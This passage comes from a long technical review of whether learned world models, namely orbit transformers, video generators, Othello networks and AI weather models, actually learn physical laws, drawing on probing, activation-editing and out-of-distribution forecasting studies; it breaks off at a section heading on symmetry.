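The force that Internò and colleagues recovered was also only approximate, with an average error of 24.5%. In their test on our solar system, the correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and the strength of the force on Uranus was wrong by about 70%. Even an accurate reading would not show that the model's dynamics are right, because a state can remain perfectly readable while predictions of how it changes are wrong, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) demonstrated in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*.

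Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn the dynamics of a simulated supernova. A linear probe for the internal energy had an error of about 140%, while full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%. The fine-tuned network had learned the new task from the new data, so its success was little evidence of what it had learned in earlier training.

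The findings on orbits are compatible, because the transformer's activations can contain approximate information about force even if fine-tuning fails to use it. The disagreement is partly about whether a model has learned the law if it contains this information, or only if fine-tuning can use it. Vafa and colleagues focus on fine-tuning because people use large pretrained models as tools for new tasks. For that purpose, knowledge that disappears after a little further training has limited value.

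### A sudden thrust and a third body

A more direct test would use motion for which Kepler's method and Newton's law give different predictions. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model that computes forces would generalise far beyond its training data, while one that fits curves would fail there.

In the first case, a spacecraft circles a star of the Sun's mass at 1 AU, and a brief thrust raises its speed by 20%. According to Newton's law, it then follows a new elliptical orbit and reaches its greatest distance from the star, 2.57 AU, about 1.2 years later. A transformer that receives only the last two positions has all the information it needs once both come from the new orbit. A typical training set also contains similar inputs, because many elongated orbits pass through similar positions at similar speeds.

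A transformer with a context of 100 receives 98 positions on the circle and two on the new ellipse, a combination that no undisturbed orbit produces. If it fits one ellipse to all of them, it will predict that the spacecraft stays close to 1 AU. Training with noisy contexts could make this worse, because it teaches the network to treat small departures from a smooth curve as errors. The predictions should recover once the old positions have dropped out of the context. Whether a given thrust is out-of-distribution can therefore depend on the transformer's context length.

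The second example adds another star of equal mass. Under Newton's law, the pulls of the two stars add up, so a planet exactly halfway between them has no acceleration. Kepler's method would make it curve around one of the stars. The short-context transformer would probably fail too, because it has learned the force around a single star, has no input for the position of a second one and was never trained on examples in which two pulls combine. Although a probe can read the learned force with an R² of 0.999, that force is much less general than a universal law of gravitation.

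The transformer of Vafa and colleagues receives the positions of several planets, but the simulator that generated its training data leaves out the planets' gravitational pull on one another. The planets in that data therefore pass one another without any effect. A model that had learned the simulator's law perfectly would predict no effect in a new system either. Testing it with planets that attract one another would change the law, so a fair test would need new training data.

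Small disturbances would also be hard to detect. According to *Keplerian Motion vs. N-body*, in the documentation for the orbit calculator jorbit, Jupiter's pull moves main-belt asteroids about an arcsecond (1/3600 of a degree) from their predicted ellipses within a few weeks. For an asteroid 2.7 AU from the Sun, one bin in the original experiment spans about 1,100 arcseconds as seen from the Sun, so the difference would go undetected for a long time. Three bodies of similar mass would make a clearer test because their motion is usually chaotic, and Liu notes that the geometric method fails for chaotic motion.

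*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) includes a test that combines both examples. It simulates three bodies that attract one another, changes the position or velocity of one body at one moment, and recalculates what happens next. A learned world model must then choose the correct outcome from a set of candidates. The test covers only the next observation, and choosing from candidates is easier than generating a prediction. It is also meant to test whether an added module improves a world model, not to distinguish Kepler's method from Newton's law. To distinguish them, one could train short-context and long-context transformers on several interacting bodies, push one body, and compare the transformers' rollouts over many steps.

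## Whether the rule is present inside the network but unused

A video model that shows a ball slowing down for no reason may still represent the ball's correct speed internally. Esmati and colleagues found physical information inside three video generators, much as linear probes could recover the force from the short-context orbit transformer. If a model has the information, a better way of generating videos might be enough to correct the motion, but otherwise the model needs different training or a different architecture.

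Three claims about a quantity such as a ball's speed need separate evidence: that a probe can read it from the network's activations, that the network uses it to predict the next frames, and that the network still does so at speeds missing from its training data.

### How a linear probe works

A video transformer cuts a clip into patches. After each of its layers, also called blocks, it holds a list of numbers for every patch, the activations. To probe for a quantity q, such as speed, researchers freeze the network, run clips with known values of q through it and average each clip's activations into one list h. They then fit

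q̂ = w · h + b,

where w · h is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. They choose the weights w and the constant b to minimise the squared error on some of the clips, then test the probe on the others. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(q − q̂)² / Σ(q − q̄)²,

where q̄ is the average of q. For example, speeds spread evenly between 1 and 4 have a variance of 0.75, so a probe with a typical error of 0.1 has an R² of about 0.99. Guessing the average every time gives 0.

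A high R² shows that h contains the speed in a simple form. It doesn't show that later layers use the speed, because the researchers chose the weights w and the network may never compute that particular sum. The probe may also be doing some of the computation itself. The opening frames determine the speed, so a flexible enough probe could calculate it from the raw images.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which a probe is also trained on arbitrary labels. If it learns them, its results on the real labels may come largely from its own flexibility. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues ran a similar check by shuffling the true values among their videos, and the average R² fell to −0.06.

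Other controls apply the probe to the raw input or to an untrained network. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained transformers to predict images of two moving discs. A probe with one hidden layer scored almost as well on untrained networks as on trained ones in all but one version of the task, so its success is weak evidence of what the trained networks had learned.

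### Editing the activations

To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers can edit the activations and watch the output. The smallest edit that changes a linear probe's reading from q̂ to a chosen value q* is

h* = h + (q* − q̂) w / |w|².

If editing the network's internal representation of a ball's speed makes the generated ball move at the new speed, the edit has changed something the network uses. Amnesic probing instead removes the speed information and measures how the network's behaviour changes.

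The best-known edits of this kind come from studies of Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of moves and found that probes could read the board from its activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit that board. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in the same year that a linear probe can read the board if it labels pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. A later analysis describes the network as a "bag of heuristics" that works out the board with many local rules, each covering a few squares, rather than one general procedure.

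Some of the edited boards could not arise in any legal game, and Brodjian and colleagues found that edits worked on these as well as on reachable ones. This is evidence that, in standard Othello, the network uses its board even in positions outside its training data, at least to predict the next move.

They then changed the environment but kept the same architecture. The table shows how well a linear probe could read the state (1 is perfect) and how well two kinds of edit worked. An edit scores +1 if the prediction matches the edited state and −1 if it still matches the old one. The "inverse map" is a separate network that converts a desired state into a full set of activations.

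| Environment | Linear probe | Edit with the probe | Edit with the inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Simpler placement rule | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Simpler placement rule, no flipping of pieces | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement rule, no flipping of pieces | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Two moving discs | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

The probe was perfectly accurate in the game where edits failed most completely. In that game, the square always determines the colour of the piece on it, so storing colour separately would add no information.

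The discs move at constant velocity, so they obey the same law as the ball in uniform motion. After an edit, the linear probe gave exactly the new position, yet the predicted image hardly changed. Brodjian and colleagues think that the network shifts its recent images along and redraws them, without computing where the discs are in space. The inverse map succeeded because it wrote a rough version of the next image into the network.

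This suggests that a network represents only as much of the state as its predictions require. To test this, Brodjian and colleagues made the network predict each image from a new viewpoint, and gave it the viewpoint only after it had computed its activations. With images of eight pixels, the score for edits made with the probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55.

### Physical quantities in video models

Esmati and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could classify clips as physically possible or impossible from the activations of a single block in the video generators WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. In an impossible clip, an object might vanish behind a screen. To obtain the activations, they ran each generator backwards from the clip to noise in 100 steps.

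Averaged over two benchmarks, accuracy was 81% for WAN and 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2, a latent predictor that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. Probes on the compressed clips that the generators take as input were only 50% accurate, no better than chance, so the transformers themselves had made the difference readable. The best results came from block 22 of 30 in WAN, 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and 17 of 28 in LTX. On IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with moving cameras, accuracy was only about 55% to 68% for all models.

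The team also used the falling-ball clips of Kang and colleagues. The R² for the ball's initial velocity was 0.88 in WAN and at least 0.99 in the other two generators.

How models compare depends on the probe, however. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues tested a larger LTX model on pairs of similar clips in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), counting a pair only if the probe classified both clips correctly. With a linear probe, LTX scored 50% and the original V-JEPA 48%. With a probe that could compare different moments in a clip, LTX scored 83% and V-JEPA 95%.

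Kneifl and colleagues estimated speed, direction, momentum and gravity from the activations of Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, using 200 simulated videos for each of three scenarios. Gravity shows only in how speed changes, so it cannot be measured at a single moment. Yet activations from a single time step gave an R² for gravity between 0.41 and 0.81, compared with about 0.1 for the compressed video at the same step. The networks had therefore combined information from several moments. They stored it mainly at the object, because patches on and around the ball, 1% to 2% of the total, gave better estimates than the whole picture.

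They also edited the direction of a rolling ball during the early, noisy part of generation, using only random seeds with which the ball normally rolled left. Edits towards the right reversed some of these balls in all three models, while edits towards the left reversed none. In each model, the rightward edit worked more often than a written prompt asking for a ball rolling right, which reversed 30% in Wan and at most 4% in the others. This is good evidence that the generators use direction. The team could not find working edits for the other quantities, partly because it had too few videos to fit such detailed probes.

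Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which analyse videos rather than generate them. In V-JEPA 2, the accuracy of probes for impossible events jumped from about 50% to between 85% and 95% roughly a third of the way through the network. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction became readable only at the depth where this jump occurred.

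When the team blocked attention between nearby patches in these layers, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on impossible events fell from 78% to 62%. Accuracy at classifying photographs stayed at about 33%. This shows how the network computes direction, but not whether it uses direction to make predictions. Editing along 20 probe directions at once changed the direction that a separate probe decoded, but the team did not check whether it also changed the network's predictions.

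The parts of the activations that encode direction overlapped with those that reveal impossible events no more than random parts would. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence against the network using one physical state for every task, as a simulator does.

Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, found a weaker signal. They probed CogVideoX-2B using about 3,600 videos made by seven other generators and rated by people for physical common sense. They measured AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random plausible video above a random implausible one, where 0.5 is chance. The best AUC was 0.64, at block 10 of 30, compared with 0.54 for the compressed videos.

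Esmati and colleagues suggest that Tang's team lost information by adding noise directly to the videos instead of running the generator backwards. In their own experiment, cutting the backward run from 100 steps to 20 reduced accuracy from 82% to 57%. But Kneifl and colleagues also added noise directly and still read speed and direction accurately. Human ratings of varied generated videos are probably just harder to predict than the speed of a simulated ball.

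### Were the situations outside the training data?

None of these studies of video models tested speeds or other physical values known to be missing from the model's training data. Esmati and colleagues tested their probes on held-out clips from the same datasets.

The other studies tested whether a probe still works in scenes that are new to it. Kneifl and colleagues changed the background, the camera angle, the shape of the object or the number of balls, then used ten videos from the new scene to adjust the probe's scale and offset. The median R² fell only from 0.98 to 0.88 in Wan and from 0.98 to 0.91 in CogVideoX, but from 0.84 to 0.30 in Open-Sora. Joseph and colleagues trained probes on one half of the picture and tested them on the other half, where the probes worked well only after the jump a third of the way through the network.

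When Tang and colleagues trained probes on videos from one generator and tested them on videos from another, the average AUC was 0.54, close to chance. Much of what the probes learned was therefore specific to one generator's videos.

A scene outside the probe's training data may be well within the video model's, which includes vast amounts of footage. The orbit experiment of Internò and colleagues comes closest to a real out-of-distribution test, and its probe could still recover the force approximately.

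### Two explanations for the gap

If a model encodes more physics than its videos show, one explanation is that the network computes the right motion but a later step in generation loses it. The other is that the information can be read from the network but has no influence on the motion.

The reversed balls are evidence for a fault in generation, because they show that at least direction influences the video. Kneifl and colleagues also cite *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026), which traces errors to attention heads that fix the motion too early.

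The disc experiment supports the other explanation, since position could be read from the network but editing it had almost no effect. But the network was small and did not use diffusion, so large video generators may work differently.

To test which blocks matter, Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block at a time during generation and used their probes to judge how plausible the resulting videos were. In WAN, noise did the most damage around blocks 3 to 5, although the physical information was most readable at block 22. This could mean that the readable information does not control the motion. But noise in an early block also disturbs every later block, so it might do the most damage there even if the network does use the information at block 22.

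Both explanations assume that the right information is present while the model generates a wrong video. The experiments with existing clips do not show this, because the network receives a noisy version of the whole clip, including the motion it is supposed to predict. In the noisiest tests by Kneifl and colleagues, the noise was 10,000 times as strong as the video, and a linear probe on this input found nothing. The transformer still extracted speed and direction, and it must have done so from faint traces of the clip in the noise, because the only clean frame showed neither. A model that starts from pure noise has no such traces in its input.

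The ball models of Kang and colleagues would allow a more direct test. One could take a model trained on speeds from 1 to 4, show it the opening frames of a ball at speed 6, and probe each block while it generates the rest. If the generated ball slows to 4.5 but the activations still indicate 6, the network represents the right speed but fails to use it. If the activations already indicate 4.5, the error arises earlier in the computation. The probe would also need training examples at speed 6, because weights fitted to slower balls might not work at that speed.

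### Guidance during generation

If a video generator has the right physics but fails to apply it, guidance during generation might lead it to do so. One method generates several videos and keeps the one a scoring model rates highest. Another, gradient guidance, changes each unfinished video in the direction that raises its score.

*Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used V-JEPA 2 to calculate the score. The model receives the first part of a generated clip, predicts the features of the next part and compares them with the features of what the generator produced. A closer match means a higher score. The table shows results on Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated videos with footage of what really happened.

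| Generator and input | No guidance | Gradient guidance | Best of 16 videos | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLDM, one image | 27.8 | 27.9 | 32.9 | 33.4 |
| MAGI-1, one image | 29.8 | 29.8 | 36.6 | 36.3 |
| MAGI-1, three seconds of video | 55.2 | 55.0 | 60.3 | 62.0 |

Gradient guidance alone made almost no difference, while choosing the best of 16 videos added about 5 to 7 points. The generators can therefore produce better motion than they usually do. But V-JEPA 2 is a separate model, so the gain does not show that the generators' own activations could have identified the better videos. People also noticed only a modest improvement. On the same benchmark, they judged the MAGI-1 videos made with both guidance and selection more plausible in 55% of the comparisons where they had a preference.

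Tang and colleagues started generating four videos, scored them using the generator's own activations, and dropped the lowest-scoring ones partway through. On PhyGenBench, a benchmark of 27 physical laws, CogVideoX-2B scored 0.515 with this method and 0.490 when the choice was random. They also list 0.370 for the unaided model, a figure taken from an earlier paper. A random choice should be no better on average than a single video, so most of the apparent gain over 0.370 probably comes from differences between the two papers' tests.

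For CogVideoX-5B, choosing between videos hardly helped, but adding gradient guidance raised the score from 0.363 to 0.496. This gain is the best evidence that a generator's own activations can improve its physics. For Wan 2.1, choosing between videos raised the score from 0.569 to 0.612, and adding gradient guidance did not raise it further.

Neither team tested whether guidance helps in situations known to be missing from the training data. Choosing among videos works only if at least one is right, so it could not correct the motion of a ball at speed 6 if the ball slowed down in all 16 videos. Gradient guidance could in principle produce motion that the generator would never produce unaided, but only if the scoring model is reliable in that situation. Yuan and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2 models weight and friction only to a limited extent, which they attribute to gaps in its own training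 data.

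## Why a model can be right in most cases and wrong in unusual ones

A world model can be wrong in unusual situations because its training data has gaps, as V-JEPA 2's does. It can also be wrong because training minimises the average error, in which rare situations have little weight.

### What an average hides

Suppose that one case in a thousand is unusual, and that a model has an error of 0.427 on it and 0.012 on all the others. (Kang and colleagues measured these two errors for one of their ball models, outside and inside its training range.) The average error is

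0.999 × 0.012 + 0.001 × 0.427 ≈ 0.0124.

If the model handled the unusual case as well as the others, the average would be 0.0120. Correcting the failure during training would therefore improve the average by only about 0.0004. A small test set would probably contain no unusual cases.

Training can preserve the failure. Changing the network's weights so that every error became 0.0125 would almost eliminate the failure, but it would make ordinary cases slightly worse, so the average error would rise from 0.0124 to 0.0125. A training procedure that lowers the average would reject this change.

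The penalty depends on the loss formula. If training used the squares of these errors (0.000144 and 0.182), the unusual case would contribute more than half of the total. But a video model's loss compares images, not speeds. Once the generated ball no longer overlaps with the real one, drawing it farther away does not increase the pixel difference, so the penalty for a wrong prediction has an upper limit.

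Developers can give rare cases more weight in the loss, but this doesn't help with cases that never occur in the training data.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature or heuristic that predicts well on the training distribution but is not the governing rule. For example, a network trained on photographs of cows in fields can recognise them by the grass, and will then miss a cow on a beach. Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that shortcuts cause many of deep learning's failures.

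A shortcut that matches the law on the training data, like the halving rule for fast balls, has the same training loss as the law. Sometimes a shortcut's loss is even lower. Suppose one model forecasts temperature from the state of the atmosphere, and a second does the same but lowers any forecast above the local record to the record itself. No temperature in the training data exceeds the record, so every forecast above it is too high. The cap therefore reduces some errors and causes none during training, but it can cause errors on a day that breaks the record.

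### Taxi routes in New York

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of such a failure in transformers that give directions in New York. The environment is a finite set of states, such as the intersections, with fixed rules for moving between them.

Checking whether each suggested turn is legal is a weak test, because many intersections allow the same turns. Vafa's team based stricter measures on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which implies that any two different states have some continuation that is possible from one but not the other. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow exactly the same continuations, while routes that end at different intersections should allow different ones, though the difference may appear only after several turns.

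The transformers gave accurate directions nearly every time but did poorly on these measures. The street maps that the researchers reconstructed from the models contained many nonexistent streets. According to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, all the navigation models failed when the researchers added detours. A detour probably takes a model to places from which it has rarely had to find a route, where errors in its map start to affect its directions.

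Transformers trained on random choices formed more accurate world models. Keyon Vafa explained this with Othello, where random players make the full set of possible moves, including bad ones that champions would avoid. The expert recordings of Push-T similarly lacked the bad moves that experts avoid.

The group's later study, which introduced the inductive bias probe, suggests a reason for the faulty maps. The networks in that study confused Othello boards that had the same legal moves. A network that gives directions could similarly confuse intersections that allow the same turns, and its directions would still be legal.

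### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting is the best natural test of world models in unusual situations. An AI weather model takes in the state of the atmosphere on a global grid, predicts the state some hours later, and feeds each prediction back in to forecast several days ahead. Forecasters also have conventional models that calculate the same changes from the equations of physics, so they can compare both kinds of model on the same storm.

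Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed strong storms from this data and retrained a model called FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers deleted every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data.

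They also trained versions on the full data and on data with a random quarter removed but all the strong storms kept. They trained five networks on each dataset, each with different starting weights, and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

Networks trained on strong storms forecast the fall in pressure fairly well, although they made the storms somewhat too weak. In forecasts from networks trained without such storms, the fall slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely went below 980 hPa. When these networks started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. The ball models of Kang and colleagues made a similar error when they slowed fast balls towards speeds in their training data.

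The usual scores did not show the problem, because the networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker storms and the paths of the Category 5 storms.

The result was better when strong storms were missing from the training data for only one ocean. Networks trained without them in the western Pacific, but with them elsewhere, predicted that all the tested Pacific storms would intensify, many to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full dataset. A similar experiment in the North Atlantic also partly succeeded. The networks could therefore apply some of what they had learned about strong storms in other oceans to one where they had seen none.

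Storms outside the tropics did not help FourCastNet, although its training data still contained many with pressures below 988 hPa. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour, while storms at higher latitudes draw it mainly from temperature contrasts, which gives them a different structure. The same equations of motion govern both kinds of storm, so a model that had learned those equations could have applied what it learned from one kind to the other. FourCastNet instead seems to need training examples with a similar structure.

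Sun and colleagues also checked one physical law directly. Above the layer of air near the ground, the winds around a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed around it, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a number that describes the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. For example, if the wind is 50 metres per second at a distance of 50 kilometres from the centre, and the latitude is 20 degrees, the pressure surface must rise outward by about 5.4 metres per kilometre.

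ERA5 satisfies this balance, but FourCastNet's forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre. The networks trained on all storms satisfied it hardly better than those trained without strong storms, so the fairly good Category 5 forecasts from the networks trained on all storms did not depend on this law. The missing balance also cannot explain why only some of the networks failed.

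This is strong evidence about FourCastNet, because the researchers controlled which storms it trained on. They chose FourCastNet partly because training it takes little compute, and newer models might behave differently.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in several newer models. The team used the models without retraining them. It collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a location broke the location's 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. It found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The test covered 244,450 land locations twice a day, so heat records made up about one case in 1,100.

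The AI models were compared with HRES, a high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European weather centre ECMWF. Over all cases, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks), but Pangu-Weather did not. All three predicted wind better than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time. The gap was largest in short forecasts and narrowed beyond five days.

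The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. A cap on the forecasts would have this effect. If the record is 38 degrees and a model never forecasts anything higher, its error is at least 3 degrees when the temperature reaches 41 and at least 5 when it reaches 43. Zhang and colleagues describe the pattern as an implicit soft cap.

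In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) objected in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that the comparison was unfair. The AI models in the earlier study give a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, so they do best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose 36 and 40 degrees are equally likely and the record is 39. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38, which is below the record even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it. A model that applied the laws of physics perfectly would give the same forecast if it had the same uncertainty and also minimised squared error.

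HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, so it doesn't average in this way. Selecting only the cases in which a record occurred also favours extreme forecasts. To account for this, Zhang's team repeated the test on cases chosen by the forecast instead of the outcome, and HRES still did better.

Averaging probably doesn't explain the whole gap. It should matter least in short forecasts, which are the least uncertain, yet the gap was largest there. However, HRES's errors grow with lead time, which would narrow the gap in long forecasts.

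Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent different possible outcomes. They tested two AI models from Google, GenCast and FGN (also called WeatherNext 2), on heat in 2022. They compared these with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, with and without a statistical correction fitted to its past errors.

One measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record occurred and 0 if not. The table shows how much each ensemble improved this score three days ahead, and how often a record exceeded every forecast in the ensemble.

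| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records above every forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| FGN | 24% | 9–17% |

This is good evidence that AI models no longer do worse than physics-based ones on record heat merely because it is rare. It is weaker evidence about whether they apply the laws of physics. A simple statistical correction also greatly reduced the number of records the physics-based ensemble missed, so part of that ensemble's weakness was a systematic error. Wessel's team does not rule out that the AI models have difficulty extrapolating.

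The result also depends on what counts as the true weather. The main comparison used ECMWF's operational estimate, on which both AI models had trained. ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases and the operational estimate contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage and had worse Brier scores than the physics-based ensemble at some lead times. The AI models again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where 50% to 52% of records exceeded all their forecasts, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

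Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke told Physics World (2026) that they are testing probabilistic AI models too and suspect these will have similar limits. They are also working on hybrids of AI and physics-based models.

### Dubai's unprecedented rain

A local weather record may still be familiar to a model in some ways. A temperature that would break the record in London is ordinary in Baghdad, and a global model trains on data from both cities.

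*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. About 60 millimetres of rain fell around the city in 12 hours, while the training data contained no more than 33 millimetres there. The AI models GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 millimetres five days in advance.

The researchers distinguish two ways a model could do this. They call it extrapolation if the model generalises from weaker storms near Dubai, and translocation if it uses similar storms in other regions that were at least as strong. The training data contained many of these storms from other regions.

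Researchers fine-tuned the weather model GraphCast on altered data in which storms similar to the Dubai storm, but outside that region, never brought more than 30 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The fine-tuned model still predicted the Dubai storm's winds and pressures, but it predicted only slightly more than 30 millimetres of rain. Its accuracy on global weather hardly changed.

The experiment shows that data from other regions strongly affect the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence against the model extrapolating, because the altered data contained false physics. A model that had learned how rainfall depends on wind and moisture would also have learned from these examples that rainfall stops at 30 millimetres. The earlier experiment with tropical cyclones avoids this problem, because it removed storms without falsifying any.

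Sun and colleagues speculate that translocation in the atmosphere might be interpolation inside the network, though they have not tested this. If GraphCast's activations for a storm over Dubai resemble those for a storm over Florida, then the Dubai storm is close to familiar cases inside the network, even though nothing like it had happened in Dubai before.

GraphCast also underestimated rare storms that its training data did cover. Five days ahead, it predicted 30 to 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours for five of the heaviest comparable rainfalls in the Northern Hemisphere between 2020 and 2023. The true amounts were 90 to 100 millimetres, and the training data included a case with 126.

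This is consistent with rare events having little effect on average error, but rarity is not the only cause. Another AI model, FuXi, predicted about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead and 44 millimetres one day ahead. The storm was equally rare in both forecasts, so rarity cannot explain the difference. Sun's team attributes much of the difference to smoothing. If a model puts a small area of heavy rain in slightly the wrong place, squared error penalises it twice, once where the rain fell and once where it did not. A weak, spread-out forecast lowers the expected error, especially several days ahead.

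### Newer forecasts of tropical cyclones

Tropical cyclones fill only about 0.5% of the points on a global grid, so a global average barely reflects how well a model forecasts them. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested the newer ensembles specifically on these storms. For the 2025 season, FGN gave better probabilities for a storm's position than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast did so for 78%.

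A model can reproduce a physical relationship correctly but still get the size of an extreme wrong. Both AI models made the strongest winds too weak, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference data, with a bias below 10%. Chalumeau and colleagues found that, after allowing for the weaker winds, the AI models reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure in the reference data.

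The predicted winds are too weak partly because of the training data. Its grid points are about 28 kilometres apart, too far to capture the narrow band of strongest wind near a cyclone's centre, so even a model that reproduced the data perfectly would underestimate those winds.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind addressed this problem with WeatherNext Cyclones. The model trains on 20 terabytes of global weather data and about 10 megabytes of records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, including their maximum wind speeds. A separate part of the loss applies only where a cyclone is present, so calm weather elsewhere cannot reduce its weight.

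On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's wind speed errors were smaller than those of HAFS, a high-resolution physics-based model built for hurricanes. In three-day forecasts, they were 3.75 knots smaller, about as much as physics-based models had improved in ten years. The new model was also better at predicting rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. It scored 0.5 on a measure that divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events, while the other leading models scored just below 0.3.

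These results show that machine learning is not always poor at extremes. But the model learned from thousands of real cyclones, and the strongest were not held back from training, as they were in the FourCastNet experiment. Its success is therefore better evidence that relevant data helps than that the model can extrapolate.

Physics-based models still contribute something that the AI model WeatherNext Cyclones lacks. The US National Hurricane Center's consensus forecast of wind speed, which averages several models, was more accurate than WeatherNext Cyclones at long lead times. Adding the AI model to the average reduced the consensus error by 5% to 14% for forecasts up to five days ahead. The combination helps because, as Alet and colleagues found, the AI model's errors often differed from those of the physics-based models.

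### Accidents in video

There is no established physics-based model of everyday scenes to compare video generators with, so researchers compare them with recordings of real events. For *Dreaming in Distribution* (2026), Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues collected 1,487 clips of accidents such as falls, spills and cooking mistakes. A person marked the point of no return in each clip, when the accident became unavoidable. In one clip, a child running along a pavement has just begun to stumble at that point. The generator receives the video up to the marked point and has to continue it.

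For a subset of 510 clips, people judged whether the videos from four generators showed the recorded event and whether they looked physically realistic. Each generator ran once without a hint and once with a written warning. The table gives the shares of clips on which the judges reached a decision.

| Generator | Recorded event, no hint | Recorded event, warning | Realistic, no hint | Realistic, warning |
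|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-VACE | 6.8% | 19.4% | 21.2% | 7.7% |
| PixVerse | 8.3% | 9.3% | 23.2% | 22.9% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 10.0% | 16.2% | 33.3% | 43.2% |
| Wan-2.7 | 14.0% | 62.2% | 45.3% | 57.4% |

Without a hint, the generators usually returned the scene to routine activity. Peddi and colleagues attribute this to the training videos, which mostly show calm, ordinary motion.

Another AI model generated the warnings using only the footage before the point of no return. The warnings included the consequence as well as the fact that something was about to go wrong, so Wan-2.7's large improvement suggests that it can often depict the accident but doesn't predict it unaided. The warnings made much less difference for the other three models, and Wan-VACE's videos became less realistic.

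The 62.2% figure is uncertain (95% interval 46% to 78%). An automated judge estimated 13.2%, but it agreed poorly with people, so its estimate is weak evidence against the human one.

A model can generate the wrong event without violating physics. A child who stumbles might fall to either side, grab a railing or regain her balance, and all of these obey the laws of motion. A good generator should produce each outcome about as often as it would happen from that position. By that standard, rates of 7% to 14% seem far too low if the accident was unavoidable. But people who mark the point of no return in a complete recording know how it ends, and the signs may be hard to see in the frames before that point. Cosmos3-Super continues from only the last fifth of a second of video, which may be too short to show that someone is losing their balance.

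Peddi's team uses "out-of-distribution" to mean departures from everyday routine and does not claim that such events are missing from the generators' undisclosed training data. Videos of people falling over are popular online, so the generators have probably trained on many of them. If so, the study mainly shows how generators favour common events over rarer ones within the training distribution, and provides little evidence about prediction outside that distribution's support.

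## Building physical structure into the model

Video data will always lack some speeds, directions and arrangements of objects, however much developers collect. Another approach is to design the network so that it can represent only functions that obey part of a physical rule. This part is an inductive bias, and training only has to find the rest of the rule. The part developers choose to build in affects which new situations the model can handle.

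### Symmetry

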